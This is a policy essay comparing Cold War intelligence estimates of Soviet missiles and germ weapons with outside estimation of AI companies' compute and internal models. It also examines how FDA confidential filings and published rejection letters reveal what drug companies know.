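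Some people had strong reasons to sustain the belief in a missile gap. Senator Stuart Symington, a critic of President Eisenhower who was preparing to run for president, accused the CIA of undercounting Soviet tests. His informant, Thomas Lanphier, was an executive at Convair, which made the American Atlas missile and stood to gain orders if the Soviet force was large. The belief also helped Khrushchev, who could threaten the West with weapons he did not have.

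#### What Corona and Penkovsky added

Corona was a secret satellite programme that photographed the ground and returned the film to Earth in capsules. Its first successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable pictures of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together. According to *CORONA*, a history by the NRO, the US agency that runs spy satellites, the last version of the camera could distinguish objects five to seven feet across, but the earliest could distinguish only those about 40 feet across. Missile complexes are large, however, and analysts soon knew what to look for because the sites in the field closely resembled those at the Tyuratam test range.

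The satellite's great advantage was coverage. By September 1961 the agencies believed they had good information on more than half of the territory where ICBMs were most likely to be. The CIA's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) reported five confirmed or possible complexes. The agencies had not previously suspected two of the five, and many places they had suspected turned out to be empty.

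Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who had offered his services to the CIA and the British, told them in the spring of 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing and that the ICBM force hardly existed. He warned, however, that the Soviet Union was working hard on missiles and would eventually have many. He also passed on secret military documents that explained how the missile troops were organised. Photographs that showed no missiles in one area could not rule out missiles elsewhere, but Penkovsky's information gave analysts a reason to think that there were few to find.

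His word alone would not have been enough, but analysts had also learned that a newer type of missile had exploded at Tyuratam in October 1960, killing many of the people working on it. The explosion helped explain the delay. The first Soviet ICBM needed enormous support facilities and used fuel that could not stay in the missile for long, so Moscow had built only a few and was waiting for the newer type. Every earlier forecast had assumed that Moscow would deploy the first model widely.

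In September 1961 the agencies cut their figure to between 10 and 25 launchers. The Air Force dissented, estimating about 50. The agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers for mid-1963, this time working from construction sites. Each complex held eight launchers. For the low end, they assumed that six complexes were under construction and two more would soon follow, which with ten existing launchers made 74. For the high end, they assumed 12 complexes and 25 existing launchers, which made 121. The true number in mid-1963 was 91. That October the agencies counted between 105 and 120, according to the CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack* (1963). The same agencies' earlier forecast of Soviet launchers had been several times too high, and this one was accurate because they now had construction sites to count.

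The CIA and its partners had been right all along that Soviet industry could make rockets in quantity. In the same estimate, they put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them pointed at Europe. But they could infer little from industrial capacity about which weapons the factories were making.

### Team B

Soviet ICBM numbers rose steeply after 1963, and the CIA's *Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Attack* gives 1,527 launchers for October 1972. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* acknowledges that the agencies struggled throughout the 1960s to find a standard for judging how far the build-up would go. By the mid-1970s, conservative critics believed that analysts were now underestimating Soviet ambitions and explaining away a drive for superiority.

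The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outsiders who review intelligence work, proposed that outside experts study the secret evidence and write their own assessments to compare with the official one. George H. W. Bush, the new director of central intelligence, approved the contest in 1976. The experts, known as Team B, worked in three panels, on Soviet missile accuracy, air defences and objectives. The dispute was mostly over the objectives panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes. The CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976) lists Paul Wolfowitz, William Van Cleave and General Daniel Graham among the others at that panel's opening session, and records that Pipes hoped to recruit Paul Nitze. All were known for a pessimistic view of Soviet intentions.

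The panel concluded that the estimates had misread Soviet forces from 1962 to 1975. In extracts reprinted in *From the Archive* (2025), its members said they were looking for flaws that persisted even when the drafting team changed, and did not want to assign blame. They argued that American analysts had assumed Soviet leaders shared American ideas about deterrence, and had paid too little attention to signs that those leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

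The Backfire bomber tested that approach. Team B expected the Soviet Union to build it quickly and in large numbers, and counted it as a threat to the United States itself. Production was much slower than Team B expected. According to The Space Review, the Soviet Union eventually built almost 500 over the aircraft's whole history, and the fleet was divided between medium-range bombing and attacks on ships. Team B had repeated the mistake of 1956 by starting from an assumption about what Moscow wanted and expecting Soviet factories to produce it.

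Team B is easier to defend than that forecast suggests. *Watching the Bear*, a later CIA retrospective, concedes that virtually all collection and analysis had gone into Soviet capabilities, and that views of Soviet strategy were mostly assumed. So Pipes and his colleagues were attacking a real weakness. An internal CIA memo, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, called the charge that analysts had consistently underestimated Soviet aims "far too simplistic". But its writer thought the panel was "close to the mark" in complaining that analysts made too little effort to understand Soviet motives.

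Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B* quotes Paul Warnke, a former arms-control official, who accepted that outsiders might usefully assess capabilities but thought it obvious that they could achieve nothing by independently studying objectives. That goes too far, because every forecast of a weapons programme contains a guess about aims, and it is better to argue about that guess openly than to leave it hidden in a production figure.

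The Senate Intelligence Committee reached a more useful verdict in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode*, without trying to decide which side was right about the Soviet Union. It thought outside review was legitimate and some of Team B's criticisms were valid, especially on technical questions. But it found that the organisers had drawn the panel on Soviet objectives from one segment of opinion, which made the panel's work less valuable. Outside reviewers can expose an unexamined assumption only if they do not all share another one. People who wanted higher defence spending and opposed arms-control agreements with Moscow nevertheless welcomed the panel's conclusions.

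### Germ weapons in a civilian organisation

While Americans argued over Soviet missiles, they missed most of the Soviet germ weapons programme, which, unlike the missiles, they could not count. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and production of germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s. It passed as a civilian producer of vaccines and medicines, and the disguise was a good one because it did make those products.

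Western governments had a warning in April 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk, an industrial city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals, but American officials suspected that a military laboratory in the city had accidentally released spores into the air. Autopsy results and a map of where the victims had been could have shown which explanation was right. Infected meat usually causes anthrax of the gut, while inhaled spores cause it in the chest. Meat also reaches people through shops and markets, whereas spores drift with the wind. But the Soviet authorities controlled both the autopsy results and the information needed to make the map.

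The dispute lasted more than a decade. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had advised the US government, thought the official Soviet explanation plausible, and in 1988 Soviet doctors came to the United States to present it. In 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military had been responsible, and Meselson was able to take a team to the city. They found that most of the victims had been in a narrow strip of land downwind of the laboratory on a single day. Tissue samples that two local pathologists had hidden from the authorities showed that the victims had inhaled the spores.

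The American suspicion had been correct, but it would not have led anyone to Biopreparat, because the Sverdlovsk laboratory belonged to the defence ministry. Proof of the accident would have revealed that the Soviet military was working with anthrax, but nothing about the supposedly civilian institutes elsewhere.

Defectors revealed the work of Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons organisation. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in 1989 while on a trip to France. He explained the organisation's purpose and described its work on plague and other diseases. Britain and the United States confronted the Soviet leadership, which allowed their experts to visit several sites in 1991. The hosts denied the allegations and kept the visitors away from much of what they wanted to see. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy head and one of the officials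 who dealt with the visitors, left for the United States in 1992. He gave a much fuller account than Pasechnik, who had run a single institute, because he had helped to run the whole programme. The two men's agreement on the main facts was strong evidence. Some details rested on Alibek's word alone, and other specialists doubted his more dramatic claims about genetically engineered viruses.

#### Why a satellite could not read a fermenter

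An ICBM launch site has one purpose. It needs concrete pads, a railway, fuel storage and usually anti-aircraft missiles nearby, and it looks much like every other site of its kind. A fermenter is a steel tank for growing microbes. It stands indoors, and the same tank can produce a vaccine, an antibiotic, animal feed or anthrax. The difference is which microbe is inside and what the staff plan to do with it. A satellite photograph might show guards, unusual ventilation or storage bunkers, but a plant that handles dangerous diseases for vaccine research could have all of these for innocent reasons.

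There may also have been no stockpile to find. The agencies had noted in their 1956 bomber estimate, which the CIA history reprints, that most germ agents do not keep well in storage, so an army would have to rely on fresh production in wartime. A country could therefore have a serious germ-weapons capability and almost no weapons. Analysts went wrong on missiles by treating what the factories could make as though it already existed, but the ability to produce germ weapons was most of the threat, and in peacetime it looked like a pharmaceutical industry.

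### How far the comparison with AI companies holds

The largest difference is legal power. President Eisenhower could not send an inspector to the Fili plant or prosecute its manager for lying about output. If the legislature allows it, a government can demand records from a company on its own territory, question its staff, test its model and punish false statements. It does not need to base policy on evidence gathered from outside, as Washington did in the 1950s, though such evidence can still guide its questions. Foreign companies present the difficulties Washington faced, although a company that sells or publishes its models gives outsiders more to test than Moscow did.

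The visits to Biopreparat show the limits of a right of entry. Western experts went inside the buildings, guided by information from defectors, and still could not establish everything that had gone on there.

Officials assessing AI companies could also make the mistake of inferring stock from capacity. A company's supply of AI chips limits how large a model it could train, but it is poor evidence of what the company has trained. The company may be using most of its chips to serve customers, just as Soviet rocket factories were busy making missiles for use against Europe. Once a strong model exists, however, capacity is a good guide to how widely the company can use it. Each additional missile needed materials, a launcher and a crew, whereas copying a model costs almost nothing, and the company can run as many copies as its chips allow. Officials should therefore be cautious about inferring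 from computing power that a dangerous capability exists, but if a company has one, they should readily assume that the company can use it on a large scale.

Like the fermenter, an AI model can be used for legitimate or harmful purposes. The same model may find a software flaw for an engineer who wants to repair it or for a criminal who wants to exploit it, and a photograph of the data centre will not show which. But an evaluator with access to the model can give it a task and see what it does, whereas no comparable test could reveal a Soviet fermenter's purpose. The evaluator is worse off when a company has tested its model badly, because the company then has no accurate record of what the model can do. Soviet leaders knew how many launchers they had, so there was an accurate count for Penkovsky to steal.

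Insiders should be easier to find at AI companies than in the Soviet Union. Penkovsky was executed for spying. An AI researcher who talks to the government may lose a job or face a lawsuit, which are serious risks but much weaker deterrents, and researchers often move between companies. A public body will therefore have more witnesses than the CIA had in Moscow, but it will also hear more rumours. Belief in the missile gap ended when a human source and an independent technical source agreed, and a public body could reasonably look for similar agreement before acting on an insider's account.

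The political pressures on estimates of AI capabilities are almost the same as those on estimates of Soviet missiles. The Air Force, Convair and Senator Symington all gained from a high missile estimate. A government department that wants a larger budget can gain from a high estimate of AI capabilities, and companies have their own reasons to push the figure up or down. The intelligence agencies printed their dissents and put dates and numbers in their forecasts, so anyone can now see who was wrong and by how much. An AI agency could do the same. It should also expect the trouble the CIA had in 1956, when it changed its figures on evidence it could not reveal and Congress suspected a political motive. Showing the evidence in confidence to a few legislators from each party would help.

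Time is a harder problem for outside estimates of AI. The forecast of September 1961 succeeded because a missile complex took about a year and a half to build and satellites could observe the work. An AI company can start using a new model internally within weeks of training it, with no construction to reveal the change. American agencies took four years from the first Soviet ICBM test to estimate the number of missiles correctly, and in that time the Soviet Union deployed only a handful. If a government took four years to learn what an AI model could do, the company would have replaced the model long before then.

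## What can be inferred about AI companies from outside

AI companies cannot easily hide their buildings, their electricity supply or the number of chips they buy, and investors expect some account of what they spend. An outsider can use these facts to estimate a range for a company's computing power. They can then estimate a model's training compute from that range and assumptions about how the company uses its computing power, and guess what the model can do from past trends. American analysts made their missile-gap forecasts in a similar way, by estimating the number of missiles from factory space.

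### Estimating a company's computing power

Chip sales put an upper limit on how much computing power AI companies can have. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the AI chips it makes with Google, with the computing power of about 2 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit, according to *Our latest work*, a page from the research group Epoch AI. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's supply in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

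Spending gives a tighter limit on a company's computing capacity. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure at just under $10 billion for July to September 2026, against $433 million for all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes that each gigawatt of computing equipment requires $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for the building, land and utilities. If servers last five years and buildings 20, a gigawatt costs its owner about $5.8 billion a year before electricity, staff or profit. At its 2026 quarterly rate, Anthropic would spend about $40 billion a year, enough to pay for at most about seven gigawatts.

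Satellite pictures and local permits give more detail. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data centre has large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Diesel generators usually need an air quality permit, which lists their number and power. Analysts can also estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans. At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each and calculated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, an impossible figure for a building of that size.

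Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing power, with a plausible range from 30% to 79%. The database can miss sites below 100 megawatts, and Amazon's standard buildings are harder to assess because they have no obvious fans outside. Even when analysts know a building well, they may not know which company is renting it.

### A worked example

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, is unusually well documented. Six sources put the power of each building at between 139 and 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Dividing by 1.4, Epoch's default allowance for cooling and other overheads at sites outside the largest cloud companies, leaves 105 megawatts for computing equipment. An Nvidia chip of the type used there draws about 1.2 kilowatts, or about 2.1 including its share of the servers and networking, so each building can power about 50,000 chips. Each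 chip can perform about 5 × 10^15 operations a second at the low numerical precision common in training, which gives 2.5 × 10^20 for the whole building.

Suppose that a company trains a model in one such building. Its training compute is

peak speed × share of chips used × utilisation × duration.

Utilisation is the chips' average speed as a fraction of their peak speed. It is below 100% because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data. The table gives a plausible set of guesses.

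| Quantity | Low | Central | High | Error either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips in the building | 36,000 | 50,000 | 70,000 | 1.4 times |
| Share used for this model | 25% | 50% | 100% | 2 times |
| Utilisation | 27% | 40% | 60% | 1.5 times |
| Days of training | 30 | 60 | 120 | 2 times |
| Training compute | 3 × 10^25 | 2.6 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 | 8.4 times |

The bottom row assumes that every guess is wrong in the same direction, which gives a 70-fold range. Independent errors partly cancel. To combine them, an analyst takes the logarithm of each error, adds the squares and takes the square root:

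√(0.34² + 0.69² + 0.41² + 0.69²) = 1.11, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.

The more realistic range is therefore 9 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^26. A company could be above or below the 10^26 threshold that several laws use.

Of the four quantities in the estimate, only the number of chips can be estimated from what is visible outside the building, and it is already the most accurate. Epoch AI expects its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80% of the time. Even if a government knew the exact number of chips, the combined error would fall only from a factor of 3.0 to 2.9. A truthful disclosure of what share of a company's chips trained the model would therefore improve the estimate much more than better satellites would. Anthropic has begun to publish measurements of how it allocates its compute, and plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor those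 measurements.

### From training compute to capability

Developers also keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^26 operations would be as good as one that took 6 × 10^26 a year earlier. Outsiders can therefore infer little about capability from an estimate of training compute unless they also know how good the company's methods are, and companies guard their newest methods closely.

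In the example, if an outsider's estimate of how advanced the company's methods are could be off by six months, they have to allow for another factor of √6, or about 2.4, in either direction. That raises the combined error from a factor of 3 to about 4.2.

The last step is to convert this into capability. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. If training compute grew fourfold a year over that time, as Anthropic's spending did, and methods improved sixfold a year, then 14 points correspond to a 24-fold increase in the two combined. A 4.2-fold error would then correspond to about six points, or five months of progress, in either direction, even if the trend holds perfectly.

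Trends often don't hold. According to Epoch AI, the index has risen about twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before, a change that roughly coincided with the arrival of models trained to reason at length. A forecast made in 2023 by extending the earlier trend would have missed this acceleration.

OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in early 2026, but outsiders could measure the change only after the company published its figures in November. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss had been falling by 0.022 a year and then began to fall by 0.156 a year. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but notes that OpenAI used only a small amount of test data.

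The efficiency gain from a new method can also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers: a design might improve efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10^20 operations and 4 in a run of 10^25. Academics who can afford only small experiments may therefore underestimate how much a new method would help a frontier company.

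### How the estimates have fared

Some estimators start from released products instead of buildings. Anthropic priced Mythos at about five times as much as its earlier models, and Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, took this as some evidence that the model was about five times larger. The price could equally reflect strong demand or a shortage of chips. Shankar (2026), in *Exploring Claude/GPT Knowledge Cutoffs & Pre-training Timelines*, describes how to estimate a model's size from the obscure facts it knows, and when it was trained from its answers to questions about time. Shankar warns that there is little public information to check these estimates against.

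In December 2026, Anthropic co-founders Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, and Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had been trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. Many had used far fewer. Public estimates of training compute had typically been too high.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. In the same thread Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed 3 × 10^26 for the Opus 4 series, worked out what had probably gone wrong. Anthropic may have trained at a higher numerical precision, which gets fewer operations out of each chip. Nesov had also assumed that the chips achieved 60–70% of their peak speed and now guessed 40%. The new estimate halved the amount of text per unit of model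 size and cut the size of the model by about a third. Each of these assumptions had been reasonable.

The outsiders could test the released Claude models and knew roughly how good they were, but they overestimated how much computing it had taken to train them. This mistake is more serious with an unreleased model, because outsiders can't test it. An official who had learned the true training compute of a 2026 Claude model, and compared it with the public estimates for earlier ones, would have expected a weaker model than Anthropic had.

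Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's statement that it trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10^26 FLOPs either. "Most" leaves room for exceptions, and Nesov thinks the larger Mythos and Fable models may have used more. The statement also makes Anthropic look efficient, which appeals to investors. But IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that McCandlish admitted the disclosure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage and used it to argue for lowering the legal threshold to 10^25. McCandlish expected that threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers. A company has little reason to make a false claim in support of a rule that would regulate more of its own models.

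If the statement is true, satellites will miss some important training runs. About 5,000 of the chips in the Abilene example could perform 10^26 operations in four months at 40% utilisation. They would need about ten megawatts, and Epoch AI says it may overlook sites smaller than 100 megawatts. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier in future without any single run above 10^26 operations, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure. But finding the right methods takes many experiments, so a company that invents its own still needs large data centres, though a company that copies or steals its methods may not.

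### Published results as traces of internal models

OpenAI and Anthropic have both credited mathematical proofs to models they had not released. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, relays an account by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In that account, when the company's pretraining loss reached about 0.76, a model began to solve long-standing open problems one after another, and staff watched the answers appear in their workplace chat.

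Proofs that a company credits to its model are good evidence because anyone can check them without access to the model. If a proof is correct and the model found it, the model could do at least that much on the day the company published it, and probably some weeks earlier. The proof doesn't show how much the staff helped, how many attempts failed or how much computing the successful one took. Officials should therefore treat it as a minimum for what the model can do with the company's experts and budget.

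Published results show a minimum level of capability, and the company also chooses which capabilities to reveal. Proving a famous theorem impresses customers and alarms few people, so a company is likely to publicize it, but it has strong reasons to keep quiet if its model finds a way into a bank's network. A regulator can treat silence about hacking as an admission only if it knows that the company ran the test. Mathematical skill may suggest that a model is good at other kinds of long technical reasoning, but it does not show how good.

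### The lag between internal use and release

The lag was about six months for GPT-4 and six weeks for Mythos Preview. The figures Anthropic published in December include three unreleased models, which allows another kind of measurement. The table gives their scores on Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index, as reported by 机器之心, and their pretraining loss, where lower is better. The table dates the release of Fable 5.2 to 9 November, following Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026*, although 机器之心 places it in September.

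| Model | Month in 2026 | Index | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | August | 175.8 | 0.238 |
| Opus 5.5 (released) | September | 177.4 | 0.243 |
| Internal | September | 181.8 | 0.231 |
| Fable 5.2 (released) | November | 179.4 | 0.237 |
| Internal | November | 186.3 | 0.225 |

The lag between internal and released models depends on the measure. Opus 5.5 passed the August internal model on the index within about a month, but no released model matched the August model's loss until Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November. The September internal model was still ahead of everything Anthropic had released by early December, so public releases lagged it by more than two months.

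In November the best internal model led the best released one by 6.9 points. That is about six months of progress at the industry's rate of 14 points a year. Anthropic's own releases gained 9.5 points between Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 in November, and at that rate the lead is under four months. The error in the worked example was six points either way, so an outside estimate with a similar error could hardly distinguish a company with such a model from one without it.

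OpenAI's unreleased November model had a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, its best public model. The difference equals about two months of progress at the pace Cotra and Denain found for 2026, and well over a year at the earlier pace.

### The American reporting duty that lapsed

The United States briefly tried to replace some of this guesswork with reports. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training or planning to train models using more than 10^26 operations. The order also covered anyone with a computing cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second, a level that a single Abilene building exceeds. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

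The reports on clusters would still be useful because they would tell officials who controls the chips in a given building. The reports on models would have missed most of the Claude models released in 2026. *Training Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 paper, recommended compute only as a first filter for finding models that deserve closer examination, and advised regulators to update the thresholds and add other measures. That advice is still sound, but a filter set at 10^26 now lets through models it was meant to catch.

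### Where outside estimates help

An estimate with a threefold error can still rule out some possibilities. A start-up with 500 of the Abilene chips would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, so if it claims to have done so in a month, either it rented chips elsewhere or the claim is false. A regulator can likewise compare a company's declared sites with its spending, its permits and its suppliers' deliveries. If the declared sites account for only half the chips, the regulator can ask where the rest are.

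A government can buy some of this work. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a satellite-based model of data centres to companies, while Epoch AI publishes its method. A government can also require electricity suppliers to provide records that a research group could not obtain.

Public bodies could not tell from any of these records what a company's chips are computing. The same data center can serve customers in the morning and train a model at night, and a model that is unusually good at hacking does not need special facilities. A sudden rise in a company's computing power is a good reason to ask whether it has a new internal model, but finding out requires information from the company or its staff, or access to the model.

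## Data filed in confidence: how drug regulators learn what companies know

American law bans the sale of a new medicine until its maker has convinced the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective. To do that, the company gives the agency its test results, raw data and manufacturing methods, many of which competitors would like to see. The FDA keeps most of this material secret.

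### How the FDA learns about a drug

Relacorilant is a pill that Corcept Therapeutics developed for Cushing's syndrome, a rare disorder in which the body has too much of the hormone cortisol. In December 2025, the FDA refused to approve it for this use. The agency published its reasons a month later, so outsiders can see parts of the process that usually stay hidden.

A company must start filing information with the FDA long before it applies to sell a drug. Before testing a new drug on people, it files an investigational new drug application, which covers the results in animals, the manufacturing process and the planned trial. The trial can start after 30 days unless the FDA objects. Before each later trial, the company also files a protocol, which sets out how many patients will take part, what result will count as success and how the company will analyse the data.

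The FDA already has a list of a company's trials and their protocols, so the company cannot hide a trial from the agency or switch to a more flattering measure of success afterwards (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, 2022).

Companies also meet officials to discuss whether their trials will be good enough. The FDA told Corcept "on several occasions" that it doubted the trials could properly assess relacorilant's effect on high blood pressure, according to BioSpace's *FDA Warned Corcept of ‘Significant Review Issues’ for Rejected Drug*.

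A company's application to sell a drug contains data on each patient as well as averages. FDA statisticians use these data to repeat the company's analysis and to try others. For example, they can check whether the drug still appears to work if they count everyone who dropped out as a failure. Inspectors visit a sample of the clinics that ran the trials and compare the submitted data with patients' medical records. Other inspectors visit the factory to see whether it can make the drug to a consistent standard.

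The FDA then either approves the drug or sends a complete response letter, which lists the deficiencies and often suggests how to fix them. Corcept announced that its main trial had met its goal but that the FDA wanted more evidence of effectiveness before it could conclude that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks. Corcept cannot sell the drug in the United States for Cushing's syndrome until it provides that evidence. The company loses sales while the FDA remains unconvinced, so it has a strong reason to answer the agency's questions.

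### Secrets that a customer never sees

A drug company often buys an ingredient from a supplier that will not reveal its manufacturing process. The supplier can describe the process directly to the FDA in a drug master file. It gives the customer a letter authorising the agency to consult the file, and the customer includes the letter in its application. If FDA reviewers find a fault in the process, they send the details to the supplier and tell the customer only that a fault exists.

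The FDA does not approve master files. Its reviewers normally read one only when an application refers to it, so a file can go unread for years.

A similar arrangement could work for AI products that involve several companies. A firm that builds medical software on another company's frontier model can't tell a regulator how the model's developer trained and tested it. The developer could file those details once for all its customers. But if the developer uses a model only in-house, no customer's application will refer officials to its file.

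### How the law protects what companies file

The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to reveal trade secrets and other confidential business information unless the law authorises it. Those who do can go to prison for up to a year and lose their jobs. 21 USC 331(j) also forbids anyone to reveal secret manufacturing methods that the FDA has obtained under its main powers, except within the health department or to a court. It does not allow the agency to withhold them from Congress.

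Members of the public can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, but Exemption 4 lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential commercial information. Courts had long required proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court dropped that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), a case about a South Dakota newspaper's request for individual shops' food stamp revenue. It held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Most unpublished test results for AI models would easily meet the first condition. The Court left open whether the assurance is essential, so a careful AI company would ask for one before filing.

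*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established when a government has to pay for disclosing a secret. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to obtain licences for its pesticides. Between 1972 and 1978 the government promised by law to protect data that companies marked as trade secrets. The Supreme Court held that breaking this promise could amount to taking Monsanto's property, for which the Constitution requires compensation. Data filed after 1978, when the law openly allowed some disclosure, had no such protection, because Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in return for a licence.

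A legislature can therefore choose how much to publish, provided it sets the terms before companies file. But it may not be able to rely on Monsanto's bargain for an internal AI model, because the company gets no licence in return for filing. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies list the ingredients of each brand and allowed the state to publish the lists. The Supreme Court refused in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit like Monsanto's licence. A duty to file AI secrets is much easier to defend if the government keeps them confidential, because the secrets then keep most of their value.

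### What the FDA knew about antidepressants

In 2008 Erick Turner and other researchers compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials (51%) positive, and journals had published all but one of those, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that 23 trials were unpublished. Journals accurately reported only 11% of the trials that the FDA had not judged positive, and the rest were either unpublished or made to appear positive. As a result, more than nine in ten of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only about half of all the trials positive.

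The 2022 follow-up by Turner and colleagues covered 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The table compares the two groups. The effect size is the drug's average advantage over a placebo, in standard deviations of patients' scores.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Non-positive trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
| Effect size in FDA reviews | 0.31 | 0.24 |
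| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The journals overstated the older drugs' effect by about a third and the newer drugs' effect by about a fifth. The figure for the newer drugs is uncertain because it covers only four drugs. When the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved, the gap for the newer drugs disappeared.

Vilazodone shows how large the difference can be for a single drug. The FDA knew of seven trials, only two of which had succeeded. Doctors who relied on journals could read about only those two, which gave an effect size of 0.28, compared with 0.16 in the main analysis of the FDA's data.

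The company published two trials of another drug, desvenlafaxine, only as a combined analysis. Neither trial had a statistically significant result on its main measure, but the combined analysis, which accounted differently for patients who dropped out, produced a significant result. An official who had only the published article would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

The FDA approved both drugs despite the failed trials, because it also had successful ones. Its reviews of approved drugs are public, which let Turner and his colleagues make the comparison. They think later rules on registering trials and reporting results probably helped improve publication. But enforcement has been weak, and the government has failed to collect more than $5 billion in fines it could have imposed on companies and other trial sponsors.

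### What companies said about rejections

The public long had to rely on companies to learn why the FDA had rejected their drugs. In 2015 the FDA official Peter Lurie and five colleagues compared 61 complete response letters, which the FDA sends when it rejects a drug, with the companies' press releases. The letters contained 687 criticisms, and the press releases mentioned 93 of them, or 14%, as Gaffney (2015) reports in *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*. In seven letters the FDA noted more deaths among patients taking the drug, but only one company told the public. Companies disclosed 19 of the FDA's 32 requests for a new trial of safety or effectiveness.

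Companies issued no press release after 18% of the complete response letters in an FDA study, and for another 21% they issued one that matched nothing in the letter, according to BioCentury's *FDA study shows few public disclosures from complete response letters* (2015). None of the companies published the letter itself, as Doshi (2015) pointed out in *The many problems of the research enterprise*.

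Companies were even less open about refuse-to-file letters, in which the FDA declines to review an application because it has serious gaps. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) found that companies had disclosed 16 of 103 letters and 5% of the reasons in them.

These companies left out bad news that might have worried investors. An AI company's announcements could be just as selective about a dangerous capability.

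### The FDA publishes its letters

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 complete response letters and called this "radical transparency". *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?* (Wicks and Butler, 2025) reports that all of them concerned drugs the agency had later approved, and that most were already public. The more significant release came in September, when the FDA published 89 letters about applications that were still pending or that companies had withdrawn. The FDA promised to publish future letters promptly, after removing trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

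Under this policy, the FDA published its letter rejecting relacorilant. Corcept, the drug's developer, had said it was "surprised and disappointed" by the rejection, but investors learned from the letter that the FDA had repeatedly warned the company about its evidence. Corcept's shares closed more than 10% lower that day.

In another case, Ascelia Pharma, which makes a drug to improve liver scans, had announced only that the FDA wanted more clinical data and documents. According to PharmaVoice, the FDA's letter added that the first group of specialists to examine the scans had not found the drug superior, so Ascelia had a new group examine them. The FDA thought that knowledge of the first results might have biased the new group's training. Ascelia replied that the new group was independent and had not seen the images or earlier results. Publishing the letter thus exposed a weakness in the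 trial and let the company defend itself in public.

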